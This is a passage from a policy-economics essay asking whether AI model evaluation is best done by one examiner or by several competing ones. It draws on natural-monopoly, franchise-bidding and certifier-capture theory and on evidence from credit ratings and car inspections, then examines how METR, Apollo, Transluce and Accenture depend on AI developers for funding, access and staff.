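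A rival would be just as tempted to serve large AI developers paying $20 million each. A government that wanted small developers to pay $2.5 million could instead give each of them the remaining $5.33 million from public funds, which would cost $21.3 million a year in total. Joskow makes a similar point about food stamps, which help poor people buy food without giving anyone a monopoly on groceries.

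### What a rival would lose by leaving

With six developers, the single body needs no legal protection at a fee of 8.33, but it might charge more. Baumol, Panzar and Willig argued in their 1982 book that the threat of entry could keep its fee down. Suppose it charges 10 and makes a profit of 10 a year. A rival could offer 9, take all six developers and make 4. If the body then cut its fee, the rival could close and keep what it had earned. To prevent this, the body would have to charge 8.33 from the start, and no regulator would need to set its fees. A market like this is called contestable.

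Tye's *Infrastructure Costs and Contestability Theory* gives three conditions for such "hit-and-run" entry. A newcomer must face no costs that the existing firm avoided, and it must be able to leave without sunk costs and before the existing firm cuts its prices. Tye writes about railways and other networks, where these conditions rarely hold, and quotes critics who called the assumptions "grossly unrealistic". Joskow points out that most firms can change their prices much faster than a rival can build capacity. An AI examiner could cut its fee in an afternoon, while a rival might need months to negotiate access to a developer's models.

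How much an examiner could recover on leaving varies with what it has bought:

| Spending | What the examiner could recover or stop paying |
|---|---|
| Private test items | Little, unless another examiner buys them before they leak or go out of date |
| Security clearances | Nothing, since it can't sell them |
| Access agreements | Nothing, if they apply only to that examiner |
| Reputation | Very little, since a good record is hard to sell |
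| Staff | Most of the cost, since salaries stop when people leave |
| Rented compute | Nearly all of the cost, since the rental ends |

An examiner's only sunk costs for staff are what it spent on recruiting and training them. A hacking specialist can easily find work elsewhere, but knowledge of how one developer monitors its agents is worth less to the next employer.

Sunk costs give the existing body an advantage in a price war. Suppose it has already paid for this year's test library. Examining six developers will then cost it another 35, or 5.83 each, and any fee above that is better than closing. It could respond to a rival by charging 7. The rival, which still has to buy a library, would have to match that fee and would lose 8 in the first year. If rivals expect this response, they will stay out, and the body can keep charging 10.

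The shared body's advantage over newcomers might not last long. Joskow says the case for regulating a natural monopoly depends on sunk costs that are large and long-lived, as they are for railways and water networks. Tests for AI models go out of date so quickly that the body soon has to spend as much as a newcomer to replace them. Its reputation and its agreements with developers are harder to match. A new examiner can't buy a public record like METR's. The standard access terms that Brundage and colleagues recommend would help newcomers reach agreements with developers, but wouldn't help them build a reputation.

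### Bidding for the job

If rivals can't keep the single body's fees down once it is operating, perhaps they can do so beforehand, by competing for the right to be the only supplier. Harold Demsetz proposed this in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). A government would invite companies to bid for this right, called a franchise, and give it to the one that promised customers the lowest price. Competition between the bidders would remove most of the monopoly profit. If the government instead sold the franchise to the highest bidder, the winner would still charge monopoly prices.

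The idea was more than a century old. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, quote the English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 imagined contractors competing to rid London of its cesspools for two pence a week per house. American cities later used franchises for gas, water, electricity and trams, usually for 20 to 30 years and sometimes for 50. As conditions changed, cities found the contracts hard to adapt and enforce. From 1907, states increasingly had commissions regulate these services instead, and by 1920 more than two-thirds of states had a commission.

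Oliver Williamson explained in 1976 why this might happen. A company that has to sink money into pipes or cables will want a long contract. Nobody can foresee everything over 15 years, so the contract will be incomplete, and the government will have to renegotiate it with the only company doing the work. When the contract ends, that company has the equipment and experience, so other bidders are at a disadvantage. The government will probably need staff to check costs, judge quality and settle disputes, and will end up with something very like a regulator.

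Williamson's main example was cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970 the city offered a 15-year contract to whichever company bid the lowest monthly fee for basic service, and left prices for additional services to be set later. The city and the winning company ended up disputing price, quality and delays. Oakland had the right to penalise and replace the company, but was unable or unwilling to do so.

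Later studies of cable television were more encouraging. Robin Prager looked at 92 communities in Massachusetts and found that most had attracted enough bidders and that winners did not systematically break their promises. Mark Zupan reported that only 7 of 3,516 communities nationwide had not renewed with their existing company, which could mean that customers were happy or that no rival could compete. But when he compared 59 renewed contracts with 66 new ones on six terms, only the number of channels and the price of the leading pay tier differed significantly. Existing companies apparently did not use their position to get much better terms.

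Crocker and Masten are less impressed. More than 20% of the communities in a later survey by Prager had problems such as serious disputes, construction delays or poor service, and the studies could not show whether regulation would have done better. Joskow thinks bidding suits services like rubbish collection and ambulances, where the supplier can take its vehicles to another town and the customer can easily describe what it wants.

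### A five-year evaluation contract

An AI examiner's staff and rented computers are almost as mobile as a rubbish truck, but its work is much harder to describe than rubbish collection. Suppose a government offers a five-year contract to examine six developers. With enough good bidders, the winning price should be close to 50 million dollars a year. Finding those bidders could be difficult because that is about six times what METR spent in total in 2024. A contract of this size would probably require a new organisation or a group of existing ones.

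The government would also have to say what it was buying. A contract signed in December 2021 would have run until December 2026, and its drafters probably wouldn't have thought to include embedded evaluators or tests of unreleased models.

If the government asked for embedded evaluators halfway through the contract, the earlier example suggests that the cost could rise from 50 to 62. The examiner would either lose 12 a year or ask for more money, and the government would have no other examiner to hire. Changes in the number of developers are easier to handle because the contract could set a different fee for each number. If the fee were fixed at 8.33 per developer, the examiner would lose 1.3 a year with eight developers and 2.7 with four.

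Choosing the lowest bid could also lower the quality of the work. A bidder can save money by running fewer tests or stopping them early, which would make models look less capable than they are. The government could require a minimum number of tokens for each run, but that might be too few for the next generation of models. It could instead pay whatever the examiner spent, plus a fee. The examiner would then have no reason to skimp on testing, but also no reason to control costs, so officials would have to inspect its accounts.

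At the end of the five years, a new bidder would have to negotiate access to six developers and learn their systems. Suppose this costs 10 once, and the bidder wants to recover it within the contract. That adds 2 a year to a five-year bid, so the existing examiner could charge almost 52 a year, or 4% more than the work costs, and still win. Under a one-year contract, it could charge almost 60. A shorter contract makes it easier to respond to new kinds of models but gives the existing examiner a bigger advantage.

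The government could reduce that advantage by owning the private tests, writing access agreements that pass to the next examiner and letting the winner hire the loser's staff. If these measures cut the newcomer's extra cost from 10 to 3, the existing examiner could charge only 1.5 a year above the cost of the work, even under a two-year contract. An examination programme would then be much easier to hand over than a cable network.

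None of these measures would make it easier to judge the quality of the findings. Bidding would therefore work better for building the tests than for examining developers. A government can check that a cyber range works before paying for it, but it may not find out what an examiner missed until a model does something dangerous.

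## Does a single certifier resist capture better?

A government that can't easily check an examiner's findings has to rely on the examiner having a reason to be honest, such as its reputation. An examiner is captured if a developer bribes or pressures it into a favourable finding, and once people notice, they have little reason to trust its findings. A body that examines a whole industry has more future work to lose this way than one of several rivals does, which would be an argument for a single examiner even if it saved no money.

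### A model of bribes and reputation

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a market in which a new producer arrives each period with one item to sell. The item's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and it equals what an informed buyer would pay. Only the producer knows the quality before the sale, and buyers learn it by using the item. Without more information, buyers pay the average quality, 0.5, for every item.

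A certifier now offers to examine the item and announce its quality for a fee p. If the fee is 0.25, producers with items worth more than 0.5 will pay it. The uncertified items are worth 0.25 on average, so they sell for 0.25. A producer whose item is worth exactly 0.5 ends up with 0.25 either way. In general, producers with items worth more than 2p apply, so the certifier's chance of having a customer in any period is 1 − 2p. If each examination costs the certifier c, its expected profit per period is (1 − 2p)(p − c).

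The certifier can also take bribes. Before examining the item, it offers to declare the item perfect, so that it will sell for 1. A producer who would otherwise sell the item uncertified for p will pay up to 1 − p for the lie. The bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer, because they have to disguise it, perhaps as a consulting contract. Strausz therefore multiplies the bribe by λ, which is at most 1, so a bribe of 1 − p is worth λ(1 − p) to the certifier.

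Buyers discover the lie as soon as they use the item, and they never trust the certifier again. How much this hurts depends on the discount factor δ, which is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth today. A certifier that cares about the future almost as much as the present has a δ close to 1. It will refuse the bribe if the future profit it would lose is worth at least as much:

δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ λ(1 − p)

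Rearranging this gives Strausz's condition for honesty:

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

If c = 0, p = 0.25 and λ = 0.2, the largest bribe is 0.75, which is worth 0.15 to the certifier, and honest work earns 0.125 per period. The certifier then stays honest if δ is at least 0.15/0.275, or about 0.55.

Suppose a rival takes half of the future work, which is a simplified version of Strausz's treatment of competition. Each certifier's expected profit falls to 0.0625 per period, but the bribe is still worth 0.15, so δ has to be at least 0.15/0.2125, or about 0.71. At a δ of 0.6, a single certifier would stay honest, but two competing certifiers would take the bribe. Changing the fee wouldn't prevent this, because even the fee that lowers the required δ the most, about 0.29, only brings it down to 0.70.

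If δ is higher, two certifiers can both be honest, but they have to charge more than a single certifier needs to. With a δ of 0.8, a single certifier can resist bribes at any fee from about 0.05 up to its usual 0.25, while two sharing the work need at least 0.11 or 0.12. So honest certification can be a natural monopoly even when examining an item costs the same at any scale. Strausz concludes that price competition would leave only one certifier, because rivals would undercut each other until the fee was so low that only a certifier with all the work could resist bribes.

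The same reasoning favours outside examiners over producers who vouch for themselves. Suppose six long-lived producers take turns selling, and each announces its own quality. Each waits six periods for its next sale, so it would need a δ of at least 0.93 to be believable. An outside certifier that lies for one producer loses the future business of all six.

Strausz's condition also conflicts with keeping an examiner's fees as low as possible. If p equals c, the certifier has no future profit to lose, and it won't stay honest at any δ below 1. The shared body in the earlier example charged six developers 8.33 million dollars each, which exactly covered its costs, so in this model buyers couldn't trust it. A charity may have other reasons to be honest, such as its mission, its donors' opinion and its researchers' careers, but a government designing a single body shouldn't assume that the lowest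 fee is the best one.

### When the threat weakens

The advantage of a single certifier depends on it taking only one bribe at a time while risking its future business with every developer. A body that examined six developers at once might be able to sell false findings to several of them before anyone noticed. Its gain from cheating would then grow with its size, as its future profit does, and it would lose most of its advantage over two smaller bodies.

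Buyers also have to learn the truth, and Strausz assumes that they always do so immediately. The table extends his model to cases where the certifier has less at stake. The fee is still 0.25 and λ is 0.2.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which the certifier is honest |
|---|---|
| One certifier, which would lose all its work if caught | 0.55 |
| One of two certifiers, which would lose all its work if caught | 0.71 |
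| One certifier, with a 50% chance that a lie comes out | 0.71 |
| One certifier, which would keep half its work if caught | 0.71 |
| One certifier, which would keep 80% of its work if caught | 0.86 |

Slow detection also makes lying more attractive. For a certifier with a δ of 0.9, future profit is worth about 1.13, far more than a bribe worth 0.15. But if a lie takes ten periods to come out, the profit the certifier would lose is worth only 0.44 today. Meanwhile, it could expect to collect bribes worth about 0.56, since it would have no reason to stop after the first one.

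Errors in AI evaluations can be hard to detect, and it can be hard to show that the examiner was at fault. If an examiner wrongly reports that a model can't help build a weapon, the error may stay hidden because nobody tries, or because other safeguards stop those who do. If something goes wrong, the examiner can say it made an honest mistake or the developer changed the model afterwards. A second examiner could make errors easier to find by testing the same model, but a market with only one examiner would lack that check.

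Capture doesn't require anyone to falsify a result, either. In 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease. Strausz attributes the poor testing mainly to cost-cutting and says the producers knew how sloppy it was. An AI examiner could similarly please a developer by stopping its tests early, and an outsider would struggle to show that this was deliberate.

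### Andersen and KPMG

Buyers must also be able to stop using a certifier. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients had started leaving before the trial, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing listed American companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

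Strausz sees Andersen's collapse as support for his assumption that customers abandon a certifier they catch lying. It is weaker evidence that reputation prevents the lie. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion a year, yet Andersen risked its whole business for that client. Enron mattered much more to the Houston partners who worked on its accounts. A single AI examiner could have the same problem, since its reputation would belong to the whole organisation while a few people handled each developer.

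Customers don't always react so strongly, either. In June 2001 Andersen paid $7 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, over its audits of the rubbish company Waste Management, and its clients did not leave in large numbers then.

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Strausz warns that this could make capture more likely by reducing the future income an honest auditor can expect. But consulting contracts are also a convenient way to pay a bribe, and an auditor without them has less to lose by being strict.

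In 2005 KPMG, another of the five firms, admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes through sham shelters and agreed to pay $456 million. The Justice Department filed a criminal charge but agreed not to pursue it as long as KPMG met certain conditions. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. With Andersen gone, only four firms were big enough to audit most of the largest companies, and a conviction might have left three. The case concerned tax advice, so it is not strong evidence about the honesty of KPMG's audits. But it suggests that a firm becomes harder to punish as the number of alternatives falls.

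If developers needed a single AI examiner's approval to release a model, closing that examiner would stop every release until somebody built a replacement. Its managers could therefore reasonably expect to survive a scandal, perhaps with a fine and some resignations. In the table, a sole certifier that would keep half its work after a scandal is no more honest than either of two rivals that would each lose all their work, and one that would keep more than half is less honest. Governments could restore some of the deterrent by dismissing managers or by keeping a second examiner ready to take over, but the second examiner would need staff, tests and experience, which cost money.

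### How much a monopoly would publish

An examiner can also mislead people without lying. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies certifiers that choose how much of their findings to reveal. In the settings he considers, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard.

The earlier numbers show why. If the certifier reveals exact quality, its best fee is 0.25, half the producers pay it, and it earns 0.125 per period on average. Suppose it instead announces only that a producer has hired it. If buyers assume that any item without this announcement is worthless, every producer has to hire the certifier. The items then sell for their average value of 0.5, and the certifier can charge almost that much. It earns about four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about quality.

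Lizzeri also shows that competition can lead to full disclosure. Intuitively, a rival could offer to reveal exact quality for a smaller fee. Producers of the best items would switch to it, which would lower the average quality of the rest, and then producers of the next best items would want to switch too.

In other models, including the one in *The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007), competition leads to less information. In that paper's model, a monopoly sells ratings to too many firms, because the more firms have a rating, the worse it looks not to have one. Competing agencies rate fewer and better firms, so investors learn less about the weak ones. Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada attribute much of the difference from Lizzeri's result to their assumption that an agency and its client can renegotiate after seeing the rating.

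Vague findings may even help keep a certifier honest. Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* points out that a false certificate is worth less when certificates contain less information. Suppose Strausz's certifier only reports whether an item is worth more than 0.5. Items that pass are worth 0.75 on average and items that fail are worth 0.25, so a false pass is worth 0.5 to a producer instead of 0.75. With the same fee of 0.25, the lowest δ at which the certifier stays honest falls from 0.55 to 0.44. This is an advantage of pass-or-fail results, but a government deciding how to handle a dangerous model would need to know much more than whether it passed.

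A government can partly settle this by requiring publication of detailed results. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. A similar requirement for AI evaluations would give a monopoly examiner less freedom to be vague, although some details are too dangerous to publish.

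### What happened when Fitch grew

Credit ratings provide some of the best evidence on competition between examiners. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers and ordinary growth. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but that share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

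*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed with Fitch's market share. It compares ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006, allowing for general trends and lasting differences between industries. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) went with higher ratings from S&P and Moody's, equivalent to moving about one company in five up one step, such as from A− to A. With added controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the estimate fell to about one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

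The ratings also became less informative as they rose, which suggests that companies had not simply become safer. Ratings explained less of the difference in bond yields, the returns investors demanded. In one test, where Fitch's share was small, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with high ratings, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was large.

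Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. They predicted defaults from companies' accounts, and this worked no worse in industries where Fitch was strong. Companies also couldn't have been hiding bad ratings from S&P and Moody's, because those agencies rated practically every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. This is close to Strausz's argument. Slow feedback probably made the problem worse, because agencies rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before the final repayment is due.

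Later work has questioned the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link to inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves mention a study of insurance companies in which ratings improved when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency. The evidence from ratings therefore gives reason to worry about competition but only weakly supports a monopoly.

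### Emissions tests in New York

Leniency is easier to see in car inspections. New York State requires emissions tests, which private garages carry out at a fixed price of about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on price, they have a reason to compete by giving lenient results. They also hope to sell the owners repairs and servicing for years.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. Owners whose cars failed were also 11% less likely to return to the station the next year.

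Busy areas might simply have better cars, but several details suggest otherwise:

- Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a university or city government. They had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient.
- The effect appeared in cars from 1996 to 2000, whose results mechanics could fake more easily, and almost vanished in newer cars, for which the rules were stricter.
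- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition had no clear effect on their results.

Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the increase at established stations, although new stations without nearby rivals were stricter than average. A new AI examiner trying to win its first developers as clients might face similar pressure.

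Competition probably explained only a small part of the fraud. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A station with no rival within 0.2 miles can still lose customers to one slightly further away, so their study can't show what a true monopoly would do.

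Sweden comes closer, because it used to have a state monopoly on inspections. Habte and Holm, in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, examined 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015, after the monopoly ended, and also found more leniency where stations faced more competition. Car owners did gain something. Habte (2018), in *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, estimates they would pay about 9% more than the average price to avoid driving one extra kilometre. But only owners receive those gains, and a car that should have failed puts everyone on the road at risk.

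### Who chooses the examiner

Competition usually gives customers more of what they want, as it did at the New York garages. Patterson (2014) makes the same point about credit ratings in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. The companies that pay for ratings want high ones more than accurate ones, so lower accuracy is a failure of competition only if competition was meant to produce accuracy.

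Where customers suffer from misconduct, competition can discourage it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study of ordinary companies in which those that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only for those that faced competition. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, who became more accurate with competition in another study. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and they soon learn whether a forecast was right.

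It also matters whether a company can use several examiners at once. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that wants to seem accurate enough for buyers to believe it, but not so accurate that bad sellers stay away. If each seller can use only one certifier, good sellers choose the more accurate one, so competition encourages accuracy. If sellers can use two, each certifier has a reason to be less accurate than a monopoly would be. A government might still want two examiners to test the same AI model, but it should require both to report, so that the developer can't add or drop one based on its strictness.

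A developer that chooses its own examiner, as OpenAI did in November, is much like a car owner choosing a garage. A single body would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient examiner only if they had to use it. If they could refuse, as they can under the June executive order on government testing, even a monopoly would have a reason to be lenient, because it would lose work by failing a model. Its lack of rivals would also protect it if the public found out it had been lenient.

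Someone other than the developer could instead assign one of several examiners. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under changes that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. Assignment doesn't remove the temptation to take a bribe, and each examiner would have less future work to lose than a single body. In Strausz's model, a deposit could make up the difference. With a δ of 0.6, each of two certifiers expects future profit worth about 0.09, too little to outweigh a bribe of 0.15. If each would also lose a deposit of 0.06 for lying, both would be honest. If one lied anyway, the government could close it and give its work to the other.

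## What AI evaluators depend on now

AI evaluators depend on developers for computing power, access, permission to publish and being invited back. Many of their staff have also worked for a developer, or may do so later. These ties are a bigger worry at present than the risk described in models of bribes and reputation, that an examiner might sell a false result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

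METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 involved most of these ties. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. This was about half a year of work for one person, which would cost $130,000 to $240,000 at METR's advertised salaries.

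METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

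Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a rival would want to know how a company doubled its speed. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

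METR still benefited from reading the private version of Anthropic's report, because an evaluator that saw only the public version would have had much less reason to question it. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

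### Money

OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for its pilot, but Transluce says OpenAI will pay for compute and provide devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. More money of its own wouldn't entirely end this dependence, because Transluce would still need OpenAI's permission to use an unreleased model.

METR's critics are more concerned about where its donations come from. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't financially independent of Anthropic. The free tokens are worth money even if METR would never resell them. Coefficient Giving is the largest source of charitable money for AI work, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

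Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that it received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a think tank, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about these links if the companies were BP and Shell.

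Neither critic shows that a donor has changed a finding. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might want a flattering report, but might instead want early warning of a disaster that would destroy the investment. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* also announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, more than five times its 2024 income. That makes it easier for METR to risk offending a donor, provided the money comes from more than one or two of them.

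Anthropic's tie to the consulting company Accenture is much more direct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named and that Anthropic itself will pay for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better but neither was available yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs and named Accenture as one of its evaluators.

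If these organisations merged, losing one donor or client would hurt the new body less than it hurts a small evaluator now. But the new body would inherit all their conflicts of interest, including Accenture's. Anyone who wanted to influence AI evaluation would also need to target only one budget.

### Access

During its six weeks at OpenAI, Transluce can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but they are all on OpenAI's side of the agreement. Transluce's main protection is therefore that it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

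Apollo Research's six people are similarly restricted in talking to employees. NPR reports that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

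In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators should have the same access as employees. Its main example was the Hugging Face attack, whose causes arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) added that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody used their findings when making decisions.

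The pilot falls short of this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it accepted them.

### One examiner and a handful of developers

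If Apollo had refused, OpenAI could have gone ahead with its other three assessors. A single examiner might have got better terms. Suppose that letting an examiner in earns a developer goodwill from customers and regulators, but also takes up staff time and leads to leaks and embarrassing findings. The figures are in arbitrary units.

| The developer's choice | Goodwill | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
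| No assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow access | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Broad access | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The developer prefers to grant narrow access, and if any of several examiners will accept that, it never has to offer more. An examiner without rivals could insist on broad access, and the developer would agree because a gain of 3 is better than nothing. But if the burden of broad access were 12, the developer would lose 2 by agreeing, so it would choose to have no assessment. The examiner would then have to accept narrow access or do no assessment. Its power to refuse narrow access depends on how badly the developer needs an assessment, and for now that need comes mostly from public opinion and voluntary pledges.

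Merging today's evaluators wouldn't necessarily eliminate competition, either. Anthropic found Accenture outside the small group of AI safety organisations, and could have done so even if METR, Apollo Research and Transluce had already merged. A merger would stop developers from finding a more lenient examiner only if the law disallowed other examiners' findings or the public rejected them.

Evaluators could also agree to refuse poor terms without merging. The AI Evaluator Forum has published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators should work under, but an evaluator that needs the work can still accept worse ones.

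Developers are few enough to have bargaining power too. In the earlier example, a single body examining six developers charges each of them $8.33 million a year. If one leaves, the body loses that fee but saves $7.5 million in costs, so it is only $0.83 million a year worse off. A smaller examiner with three developers would charge $10.17 million each and save only $4.5 million when one left, leaving it $5.67 million worse off. The large body can therefore more easily risk displeasing one developer. But if three of its six left together, it would be $5.5 million a year worse off. The developers already have a place to coordinate, the Frontier Model Forum, where they could agree on what access to offer.

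These calculations don't account for differences between developers. If the developer with the most advanced models left, the examiner could say little about the most dangerous models, even if its own finances were sound.

### Staff

OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. No company would give strangers access to its unreleased models without a check like this. But a developer could also use the check to keep out a researcher who had embarrassed it before, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether that was the reason.

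Friendship is harder to screen for. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but thinks many of its staff would have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company that employs thousands. The November assessment suggests that a few people can learn a good deal about one question, but they could not monitor the whole company.

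The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It bars developers from controlling their evaluators organisationally or financially, and requires evaluators to clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

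*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the 19-page standard has many loopholes. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last week, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

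Bak-Coleman gives two examples. One evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the checklist question. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which counts partly in METR's favour, but readers still have to guess whether the talks affected the assessment.

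METR's own policy has a broader test. A conflict counts if a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of it would trust the assessment materially less. That would cover job offers, friendships and donors' investments, although METR applies the test to itself. OpenAI says its rules for the pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's training runs, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

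Some movement between developers and evaluators is hard to avoid, because few people can do this work and developers employ many of them. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees. One had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and the third had worked at Anthropic and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders and warn that the firings have left colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, embedded assessors will learn less from employees than the assessors' contracts allow.

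A merger would let managers move someone with friends at OpenAI to the Google team, as any examiner that covers several developers can. But it wouldn't add any experts, and it would leave evaluators with fewer places to work. A METR researcher who wants to leave can now go to Apollo Research, Transluce or a government institute. If all four were one organisation, most of the other jobs using the same skills would be at developers, and staff would have more reason to stay on good terms with them.

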